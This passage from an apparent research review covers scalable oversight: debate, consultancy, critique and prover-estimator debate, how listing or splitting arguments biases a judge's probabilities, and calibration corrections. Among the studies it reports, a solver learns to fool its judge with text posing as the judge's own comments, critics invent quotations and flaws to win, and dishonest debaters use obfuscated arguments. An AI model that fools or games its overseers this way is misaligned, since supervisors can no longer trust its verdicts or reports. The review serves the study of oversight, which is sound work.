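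King and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of separate answers by comparing one overall number with separate ratings of the same breakdown. But the improvement they found could come from more careful ratings or from multiplying them, and the comparison doesn't show what would happen with twice as many parts.

A cleaner test would use weak and strong arguments whose correct probabilities the researchers know. They could write each argument as one step, five steps and 20 steps, show the judge the same evidence every time, and ask for every answer as a probability. Comparing the judge's estimate for each step with the correct probability would show whether the estimates were already wrong or multiplying them had enlarged a small error. The weak arguments matter because a method that lowers every estimate looks like an improvement if the judge starts out too trusting.

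## Debate and critique: when an interested party chooses the parts

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the lists, and they had nothing to gain from a particular answer. In critique and debate, an AI system chooses what to list, and its training may reward it for convincing the judge. If so, it has a reason to list many branches that support its side, leave out those that would hurt it, and split its argument wherever that makes the argument harder to attack.

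### Two lists that cancel

Suppose a judge thinks a safety report's conclusion is as likely to be wrong as right. In support theory's formula, both possibilities then have equal support, say 1 each, and the probability that the conclusion is wrong is 1/2, or 0.50. If an attacker lists specific ways it could be wrong, and this raises the support for "wrong" to 1.6, the probability becomes 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. If a defender replies with an equally effective list of reasons why the conclusion is right, the probability returns to 1.6/3.2, or 0.50.

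"Equally effective" has to mean that both lists multiply their side's support by the same factor. If "wrong" starts with a support of 1 and "right" with 3, the probability of "wrong" is 0.25, and it remains 0.25 if both lists multiply support by 1.6. But if each list adds 0.6 to its side's support, the probability rises to 1.6/5.2, or 0.31. Two equally skilled debaters could therefore pull a judge's probability towards 0.5 when the evidence favours one side.

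The defender also needs enough good material. A long report can be wrong in dozens of ways, and the attacker can choose the most plausible ones. If the dispute is whether a function returns 7, the debater who is right may have little to add, while the other can describe several special cases in which it supposedly returns something else. Adding weak reasons could hurt the defender's case, since far-fetched examples sometimes lower a probability judgment.

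| What the judge reads | Support for "wrong" | Support for "right" | Probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The attacker's list | 1.6 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Two equally effective lists | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| The attacker's list and a shorter reply | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| The attacker's list and a reply that backfires | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

The judge may also be influenced by criticisms that the debate never addresses. If the attacker names eight flaws and the debate follows only one, even a successful rebuttal leaves the other seven unanswered. The rules can prevent this by making the verdict depend only on the flaw debated. The number of flaws listed then doesn't matter, but the verdict depends on who chose which flaw to debate and whether they could tell which flaws were real.

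Even a perfect reply only returns the judge to 0.50, which is no better than before the debate. Debate makes judges more accurate only if true points stand up to scrutiny better than false ones.

### One extra reason in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a one-sided list. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about a detective story, such as the theft of a diamond necklace. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The participant then chose between the two.

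The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in four ways and left the other side's unchanged. One rewrite used jargon, another used logical fallacies, and in a third the debater kept returning to an early piece of information. The fourth made the speeches longer and added a supporting reason, which the opponent's unchanged speeches did not address.

The longer speeches moved choices towards the side that made them by 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, so the true effect could be zero. All four rewrites together moved choices by 8.6 points (2.9 to 14.2), which is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary extra reason, because Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six language models before showing it to people, and kept only those in which the rewrite moved at least one model towards the rewritten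 side and none away from it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the added reason from that of the added length.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This looks like a larger effect than any of the rewrites had, but there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each one. The two stories in which the truthful debater spoke first may have been easier.

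### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can often question it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Consultancy resembles the second row of the table, and debate resembles the third.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, because a debate judge hears both sides, while half of the time a consultancy judge hears only the wrong one. They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a consultant defends it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after a consultant defends that, the advantage of truth is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

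Those two probabilities add up to 1.4, although exactly one of the answers is true, because each comes from a judge who heard a different one-sided case. In the worked example, a consultant for either side would bring the judge to 0.62, so the total would be 1.23 and the advantage of truth would be zero. Training a system this way would not favor the true answer. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is defending the truth, so the probabilities can't total more than 1 in this way.

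In an early large comparison, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics and science. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

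Kenton's team also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges found it equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes the assigned consultant's handicap by having a strong model, the proposer, argue for a solution it wrote itself. In consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer. In debate, the judge also hears a critic, played by the same strong model, which may agree or disagree with the solution. In both cases, the weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct.

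The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. They also examined a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
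|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judges mostly summarised what it had said instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

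In the three pairs that gained, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions, and their rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed, so criticism didn't simply make every solution look worse. This doesn't rule out that listing flaws biases judges, because the critic could agree with a correct solution, and in many of those cases the judge saw no list of flaws.

Neither this study nor the 2024 one isolates the effect of listing parts. Elasky's team varied whether the judge heard a critic, not how many points the critic made. When they removed the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the three pairs that gained. In the 2024 study, cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference. But an extra round gives both sides more room, so the added points may have had no effect or cancelled out. To separate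 these possibilities, researchers would have to add points to one side's list while keeping its best point, the total length and the other side's speech the same.

### People who start with the wrong belief

People seem to benefit from hearing both sides when they begin with a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half held a false belief about the topic. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which limited how much either could list.

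Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, though the fall could easily be due to chance. The two groups started at different levels, so their final scores are only 8.8 points apart. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising by 6.9% after debate and falling by 1.3% after consultancy.

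The results for models were mixed. With no belief planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already gets most answers right has little room to improve through a debate in which one side always defends the wrong answer.

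In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two-sided lists more directly. Their 192 participants answered hard questions with help from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so it was a good strategy to trust it. Balanced arguments give people a reason to trust it less, which helps on the other 25% but can make them less accurate on the rest.

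### What critics learn from winning

All of these debaters followed instructions to argue, but training a critic to win can change what it lists. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of its solutions. A weaker model judged whether the solver's answer was correct. The solver's reward rose and the critic's fell as the judge sided with the solver more often.

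Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text made to look like the judge's own comments, and its accuracy soon declined. Training against an answer key, which supervisors wouldn't have for the problems that matter most, reached 77.3%.

This success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for long text. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, but they note that a tight limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

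The reward also overrode the critic's instructions. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, which they often did early in training but rarely by the end. They learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them.

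Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy under the weakened judge nearly to the level under the normal judge, where the extra turn made no improvement. This is the best evidence here that a reply can undo the effect of a one-sided critique, although the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

In runs without a critic, the same study had the solver split its own work by presenting each solution as numbered steps of limited length. This did not stop the solver from exploiting the judge. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

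### Real flaws and invented ones

Critiques can help a judge find real flaws but can also lead them to accept false ones, and the early experiments found both effects. In 2024, two years after Saunders and colleagues' experiment with summaries, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that it caught more bugs than unaided people, and that on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, so they evidently rejected some.

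Newer critics find more but still invent some. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI systems that review scientific papers with individual human reviews.

| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found | Share of listed flaws that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 (AI system) | 64% | 47% | at least 3.6% |
| Human reviews | 31% | 25% | not compared here |
| CycleReviewer (AI system) | not compared here | not compared here | at least 16.2% |

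At those rates, a list of 20 flaws from Reviewer2 would contain about one invented flaw, and a list of 20 from CycleReviewer would contain at least three. Real flaws can also mislead an editor who counts them instead of weighing them. Reviewer2 finds about twice as many critical flaws as a human review and nearly twice as many minor ones, so such an editor would think less of any paper it reviewed.

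How often people accept a false criticism is harder to establish. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), models looked for plot holes in stories that supposedly had none, and people then judged whether each reported hole was legitimate. A majority accepted 23% of o3-mini's reports and 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some of these holes may have been real, so people wrongly accepted at most 23% of either model's reports. They checked one report at a time, which is easier than judging a story after reading a long list of reported holes.

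The critic's severity ratings are only a weak guide to which of its findings are true. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one model reviewed another's work and labelled 70.0% of its true findings "major" or "critical", but also 54.7% of its false ones. If half of all findings are true, those labels raise the chance that a finding is true only from 50% to 56%. The labels may be somewhat more informative than that, because the researchers counted findings of real defects as false if the defects predated the work under review.

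A list of flaws is evidence that something is wrong only if the critic would have listed fewer flaws, or weaker ones, in sound work. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) suggests that we can't assume this. It asked five models to review claims with known flaws and checked 100 of the reviews by hand. All 100 contained some criticism, but only 44 identified the actual flaw. (The sample was chosen to cover different conditions, so 44% isn't a typical success rate.) If a model criticises everything, a judge learns nothing from the existence of a criticism and has to check its content.

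### Arguments too large to check

The debate failures described so far happened because the judge reacted badly to what they read, but debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In an obfuscated argument, a debater splits a false claim into many steps, at least one of which is wrong, and nobody can find the wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example about prime numbers that Beth Barnes described in 2020, after such arguments had appeared in debate experiments.

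Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. To defend the claim, they divide the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and say of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten statements is false but has to guess which one. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and so on.

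The honest debater has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range in each round. After six rounds, the chance that their range still contains the factor is one in a million. Otherwise, the judge checks the last few numbers, correctly finds no factor among them and rules for the dishonest debater.

This failure involves no bias. Given what anyone can know, each range has a 0.9 probability of containing no factor, and a judge who says so is perfectly calibrated. But the probability that all ten ranges contain no factor is zero. A judge who sees only one branch can't detect this, and multiplying the ten answers as if they were independent gives 0.35 instead of zero.

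### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. Each debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
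3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judges a small subclaim directly.

The reward in each round depends on the gap between the estimator's direct probability for a claim and the probability rebuilt from its subclaims. Suppose the estimator gave the claim a probability of 0.6, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8. A prover who said "too low" gains 0.2 on average, one who said "too high" loses 0.2, and one who said "about right" gets nothing. The estimator receives the opposite amount. An estimator whose subclaims imply too high a probability would therefore lose to a prover who noticed.

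In the prime number example, the estimator can give each range a 0.9 probability of containing no factor and state that exactly one of the ten contains a factor. That makes the probability of the original claim zero. The prover has to show that one of these numbers is wrong. If the prover picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, they are right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1, but the tenth time they lose 0.9. On average they gain nothing, so the estimator wins without knowing where the factor is.

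An honest prover also needs an incentive. Before the first round, the prover receives a small reward, whose average size is greater if the estimator considers the prover's answer likely. A dishonest estimator could deny the prover this reward by giving a true claim a low probability. But its later estimates would then have to contradict either its earlier ones or the human's final judgment. The prover gains when that happens, and because the rewards grow each round, this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

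### What the guarantee requires

The proof that a truthful prover can win assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion differs from the truth with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

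Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Changing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, safety arguments often depend on every step being correct. If such an argument has 20 steps, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 20.

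Stability also determines how much training prover-estimator debate needs. With five subclaims per round and six rounds, an honest debater who guesses where the mistake is would find it about once in 5⁶, or 15,625, debates. For a stable argument with a ρ of 2, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 2⁶, or 64, debates to produce a useful signal. If all five subclaims must hold, ρ is 5 and the method has no advantage over guessing.

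When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can still defeat a false claim, but a true claim may also lose if the prover knows only fragile arguments for it. The estimator also needs more computation than the prover. The proven limit on how much more rises at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can't split a claim into many parts at once. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, not to each verdict. An error in an earlier definition of stability invalidated the main theorem, and the revision of July 2026 corrected it. The paper is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show whether language models trained this way would behave as the theorem describes.

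The theorem also doesn't cover a biased judge. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, formal analyses of debate define correctness by the human's judgments. The human in prover-estimator debate sees only one small subclaim, so a long list can't sway them directly. But if people tend to believe whatever subclaim they are shown, the estimator's best strategy is to predict that mistake, and both debaters will learn to treat the mistaken judgment as true.

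## Ways to reduce the distortion

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person judging one small subclaim, and the wording of the question can shift the answer. Some remedies change the wording, and others correct the judge's probabilities afterwards. Most of them make the judge's answers consistent with one another, which is easier than making them accurate.

### Equal detail on both sides

People give a packed alternative too little support because they don't think through what it contains. A supervisor can counter this by naming the alternative and describing both possibilities in similar detail. For example, the supervisor can ask, "Does the report contain a serious error, or is it free of serious errors?" If the question has to list kinds of error, it can also list the checks the report has passed.

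But better wording only partly corrects the distortion. In the experiment on students' majors, naming the alternatives removed about a third of the excess.

A supervisor could list possible errors before the question instead of inside it. In the experiment about Sarah and her pets, an unlikely example lowered judgments only when it was part of the question. A list shown beforehand can still remind the judge of a forgotten error, which justifies a higher answer.

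Balanced wording can also suggest that the options are equally likely. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious error, and a judge gives a weight of 0.3 to equal shares, as in the earlier example. With two options, the judge's answer is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.185, nearly four times the true rate.

### Asking about every branch at once

A judge who is asked about each branch separately can neglect the others each time. Asking about all the branches together, with the instruction that the answers must add up to 100%, shows the judge the alternatives.

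In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested this by telling language models to list all the possible answers to a question and divide a total probability of one among them. For open-ended questions, the list included "None of the above". The table shows the average gap between confidence and success rate for GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

| What GPT-4.1 had to give | Gap, multiple-choice questions | Gap, open-ended questions |
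|---|---|---|
| One answer with its probability | 0.263 | 0.277 |
| Two answers with their probabilities | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| All answers, adding up to one | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| All answers, with no required total | 0.223 | 0.175 |
| All answers, with no required total, then divided by their sum | 0.109 | 0.125 |

Without the required total, the improvement over a single answer shrank by about two thirds on multiple-choice questions and about two fifths on open-ended ones. Simple division worked even better than the instruction on multiple-choice questions but less well on open-ended ones, where it also lowered the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one from 0.73 to 0.67.

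Removing the catch-all category, "None of the above", widened the gap on open-ended questions more for the weaker model, Qwen3-4B (from 0.331 to 0.501), than for GPT-4.1 (from 0.100 to 0.126). Mathematics problems were an exception to the method's success. When Qwen3-4B had to list several answers to them, its accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0% and its Brier score worsened from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step solution leads to one answer and leaves few natural alternatives to list.

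Asking related questions together also shifts current models' answers slightly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) described people such as Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and records every bird species he sees. The models judged how likely Tomasz was to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he was to drive one and belong to a birdwatching club. The combination can't be more probable than the truck driving alone. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the questions separately instead of together, they rated the combination higher relative to the single statement, by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. These averages don't show that the models broke the rule less often when they answered together. Jhang had decided in advance that differences below five points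 were too small to matter much.

Partition dependence survives a required total. If a judge mixes the correct probabilities with equal shares, using a weight w, the answers for k branches add up to

(1 − w) × 1 + w × k × (1/k) = 1

The correct probabilities add up to one, and so do the equal shares, so any mixture of them does too. That is why the two earlier forms for explaining a wrong conclusion could give different probabilities even though each set added up to one. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that the pull towards equal shares weakened as people knew more about the subject, but that it affected even top experts in decision analysis.

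### Dividing separate answers by their total

A supervisor can also keep the questions separate and correct the answers afterwards. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, developed one such method, DiNCo. It addresses suggestibility, their term for a model's tendency to be more confident in a claim because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan might be 60% confident in both "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990". They add that this may not be strictly irrational, since the fact that someone mentions a claim can be a reason to believe it.

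DiNCo has the model generate rival claims and rate each one in a separate prompt. If the model inflates all the ratings by the same factor, and the correct probabilities add up to one, then the ratings add up to that factor, and dividing each rating by the total removes it.

Rivals that overlap would make the total too large, so a small language model that compares sentences assigns two weights to each. One is lower when other rivals say the same thing, and the other is lower when the rival doesn't contradict the main claim. Here is an example in which all the ratings except the two 60% figures for 1980 and 1990 are invented:

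| Claim | Model's rating | Weight for uniqueness | Weight for contradiction | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1980 (the main claim) | 0.60 | | | 0.60 |
| Born in 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Year of birth is 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Born in 1985 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Born in Seoul | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.60 |

The corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.60/1.60, or 0.375. Without the weights, the total would be 2.90 and the confidence only 0.21. If the total is below one, DiNCo divides by one, because the list may be missing an answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

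The full method then averages this figure with the share of repeated answers that agree with the main claim. The next table gives the average gap between confidence and success rate on short factual questions.

| Model | Original rating | After division | Full DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

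Division improved calibration for all four models, though Qwen3-1.7B did better without the second step. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the weights, the gap for Qwen3-8B after division was 0.358, worse than without division. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) drops the weights and uses confidence relative to four alternatives as a training target. Duplicates among the alternatives could therefore make that target too low.

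Jhang's experiment compared separate and joint questions about three options, exactly one of which was true. Four models, none among the most capable, answered questions about 16 scenarios with known correct probabilities.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Right option ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| All options together, told to add up to 100% | 8.67 | 77.7% |
| All options together, then divided by their total | 7.40 | 81.6% |
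| Each option separately, then divided by their total | 6.96 | 80.1% |

Both methods that used division had smaller errors than the instruction to add up to 100%. The difference between separate and joint questions could easily be due to chance, as could all the differences in how often the right option ranked first. Jhang therefore found no confirmed gain in ranking accuracy. Division alone could not have improved the ranking, because dividing three numbers by the same total never changes their order.

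The models' separate answers totalled 100.3% on average, so there was almost no systematic excess to remove. Dividing the answers by their total still reduced the average error from 8.44 to 6.96 points, presumably because some totals were well above 100% and others well below.

Dividing probabilities by their total makes them add up to 1, but does not necessarily make them accurate. Suppose the correct probabilities of three options are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If a judge inflates them all by a fifth, to 0.84, 0.24 and 0.12, dividing by 1.20 restores the correct values. But a judge who pulls every answer towards one half, as in the noise model with d = 0.1, gives 0.66, 0.26 and 0.18. These add up to 1.10, and division turns them into 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. All three are still wrong, the leading option is further from its correct value than before, and the average error has risen from 0.060 to 0.067.

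This kind of correction may work better on people's judgments. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which making people's probabilities coherent always improved their accuracy. The experiment covered both forecasts and events with known probabilities, but it is limited evidence that the correction would help a judge who reads safety reports.

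### Treating a gap as a warning

A supervisor can ask the whole question as well as its parts, then compare the direct judgment with the one rebuilt from the parts. This addresses a problem common to all corrections, that nobody knows in advance how a particular judge errs. In Potash's experiment, models' direct answers were much less accurate when the two judgments differed widely.

The total of a model's ratings can serve the same purpose. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings tended to have a higher total on questions the model had answered wrongly. This only works if the model rates the candidates separately. If it sees them together, it can use simple arithmetic to make the ratings add up even when it doesn't know the answer, so the total is no longer a warning.

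The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's probability of winning by at least one percentage point at 0.40, and by at least five points at 0.50. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so one or both figures must be wrong. Setting both to 0.45 improves both if the correct values are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, it makes the first forecast worse, because 0.40 was already right.

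A small gap between the direct answer and the answers about the parts does not guarantee that they are right, because they may all rest on the same false assumption. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) studied groups of people and found that coherence can indicate who knows the right answer, but that giving more weight to people with coherent answers sometimes made the group's estimate less accurate.

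A supervisor also needs to know how much a judge's answer varies when the direct question is repeated. If it varies by five points, a five-point gap between the direct answer and the one computed from the parts is no reason for concern.

### Reconciling answers through their evidence

To find out which answer is wrong, someone has to examine the reasons for each. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* automates this. A GPT-5.1 forecaster searches the web and writes a probability and its reasoning for a question. It does the same for related questions, such as the opposite outcome, a set of exclusive alternatives, or a series of increasingly broad events. A smaller model, trained on past forecasts and their outcomes, then reads all the probabilities and reasoning and revises each probability.

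The researchers tested this on 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 generated from datasets, giving the two groups equal weight. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. A contradiction here means that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes don't add up to one.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
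|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| The same, without the related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| The same, without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciling the numbers without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

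Accuracy improved, but coherence doesn't seem to be the reason. The version given ten forecasts of the same question, instead of related questions, was about as accurate, so its gain may come from reading several lines of reasoning and learning from past outcomes. Simply averaging ten forecasts wasn't significantly less accurate either. The two methods that removed every contradiction were much less accurate than the trained model, and one was less accurate than leaving the forecasts unchanged.

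The smallest possible correction treats every number as equally reliable, which can do harm. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) gives an extreme example from accounting, where a model's forecasts of companies' accounts don't quite add up. Adjusting the uncertain items most balanced the accounts with no significant loss of accuracy. Spreading the adjustment equally made the forecasts far worse, because a dollar amount that is negligible beside a company's total assets can be enormous for a small item. Similarly, subtracting 0.03 from every branch of a safety argument barely affects a branch with a probability of 0.60 but reduces one with a probability of 0.03 to zero.

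Human reviewers can examine the evidence without training a model, but they may resolve the conflict incorrectly. The method also needs someone to state how the questions are related, and the original tests covered only three kinds of relationship.

### Using more than one split

If the answer depends on how someone divided the question, a supervisor can divide it in several ways and average the results. The answer then doesn't depend on a single arbitrary division, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the divisions share.

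The earlier forms gave "faulty tests" a probability of 0.45 with three branches and 0.40 with six, when the evidence supported 0.50. Averaging gives 0.425, which is worse than the three-branch answer. But if the judge gives equal shares the same weight on both forms, we can work backwards:

0.45 − 0.40 = w × (1/3 − 1/6), so w = 0.30

(0.45 − 0.30/3) / 0.70 = 0.50

This recovers the correct value because the example follows the formula exactly. With a real judge, small random changes in the answers could make the result very inaccurate. If the six-branch answer were 0.42 instead, the estimate of w would drop to 0.18 and the corrected probability to 0.48. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction based on the same kind of model and gives preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence in people.

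Different lists can also catch considerations that a single list misses. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a smaller question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. The researchers had a model predict the cruxes for 59 basketball games from the same scouting reports its forecasts would use. The predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than a random shuffle of the two lists would have. For one game, the model predicted that free throws might matter, but its forecasts disagreed about whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

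The number of distinct cruxes per game rose from about four with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and was still rising at that point. A supervisor could therefore collect several complete reviews of a safety report, then split the question where the reviews differ. This would still miss any mistake that appears in every review.

Asking for several estimates in one reply is an inadequate substitute. On Jhang's word problems with known answers, four models were off by an average of 5.05 percentage points when they gave one number, 7.75 points when they gave several candidate estimates, and 10.51 points when they also had to weight the candidates.

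### Starting from a base rate

Lists can make a judge forget how common serious errors are in general. The judge can start from a base rate, the share of similar reports that turned out to have a serious error, and then adjust it for the evidence in the report being judged. This starting point doesn't depend on how anyone splits the question.

Suppose 20% of reports have a serious error, and a certain discrepancy appears in 60% of those reports and 30% of sound ones. After finding the discrepancy, the probability of a serious error is

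(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.33

A reviewer who notices only that the discrepancy is twice as common in faulty reports might answer 0.67. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique promoted by intelligence agencies, can cause this mistake. An analyst using it compares several explanations against the evidence. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule used in the calculation above, when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others. Describing the hypotheses in equal detail doesn't correct this departure.

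Models can use base rates well when they carry out the calculation. On the same word problems, telling models to work through the arithmetic reduced the average error from 5.05 points to 0.76. A fixed format was less reliable. In a smaller exploratory test, Jhang had models write the base rate, the change due to the evidence and the final estimate on three separate lines. The average error fell from 24.1 to 16.7 points for one Nemotron model, but it rose from 15.7 to 25.4 for GPT-4o-mini and also rose for two other small models.

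All these problems supplied the base rate. A supervisor may have no comparable reports to estimate it from, or may have reviewed past reports so lightly that many errors went unnoticed. In the second case, the estimated base rate of errors would be too low, and starting from it would make a trusting reviewer even more trusting.

### A worked procedure

Suppose a reviewer uses a language model to help judge whether a safety report contains a serious error, meaning one that would reverse its conclusion. The numbers in this example are invented.

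1. **Record the base rate.** Of the last 50 comparable reports, 10 had a serious error, a rate of 0.20. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.33.

2. **Ask the whole question before showing any list.** The reviewer gives the model the report and asks whether it contains a serious error or is free of serious errors. Over several fresh chats, the probability of an error ranges from 0.28 to 0.32 and averages 0.30.

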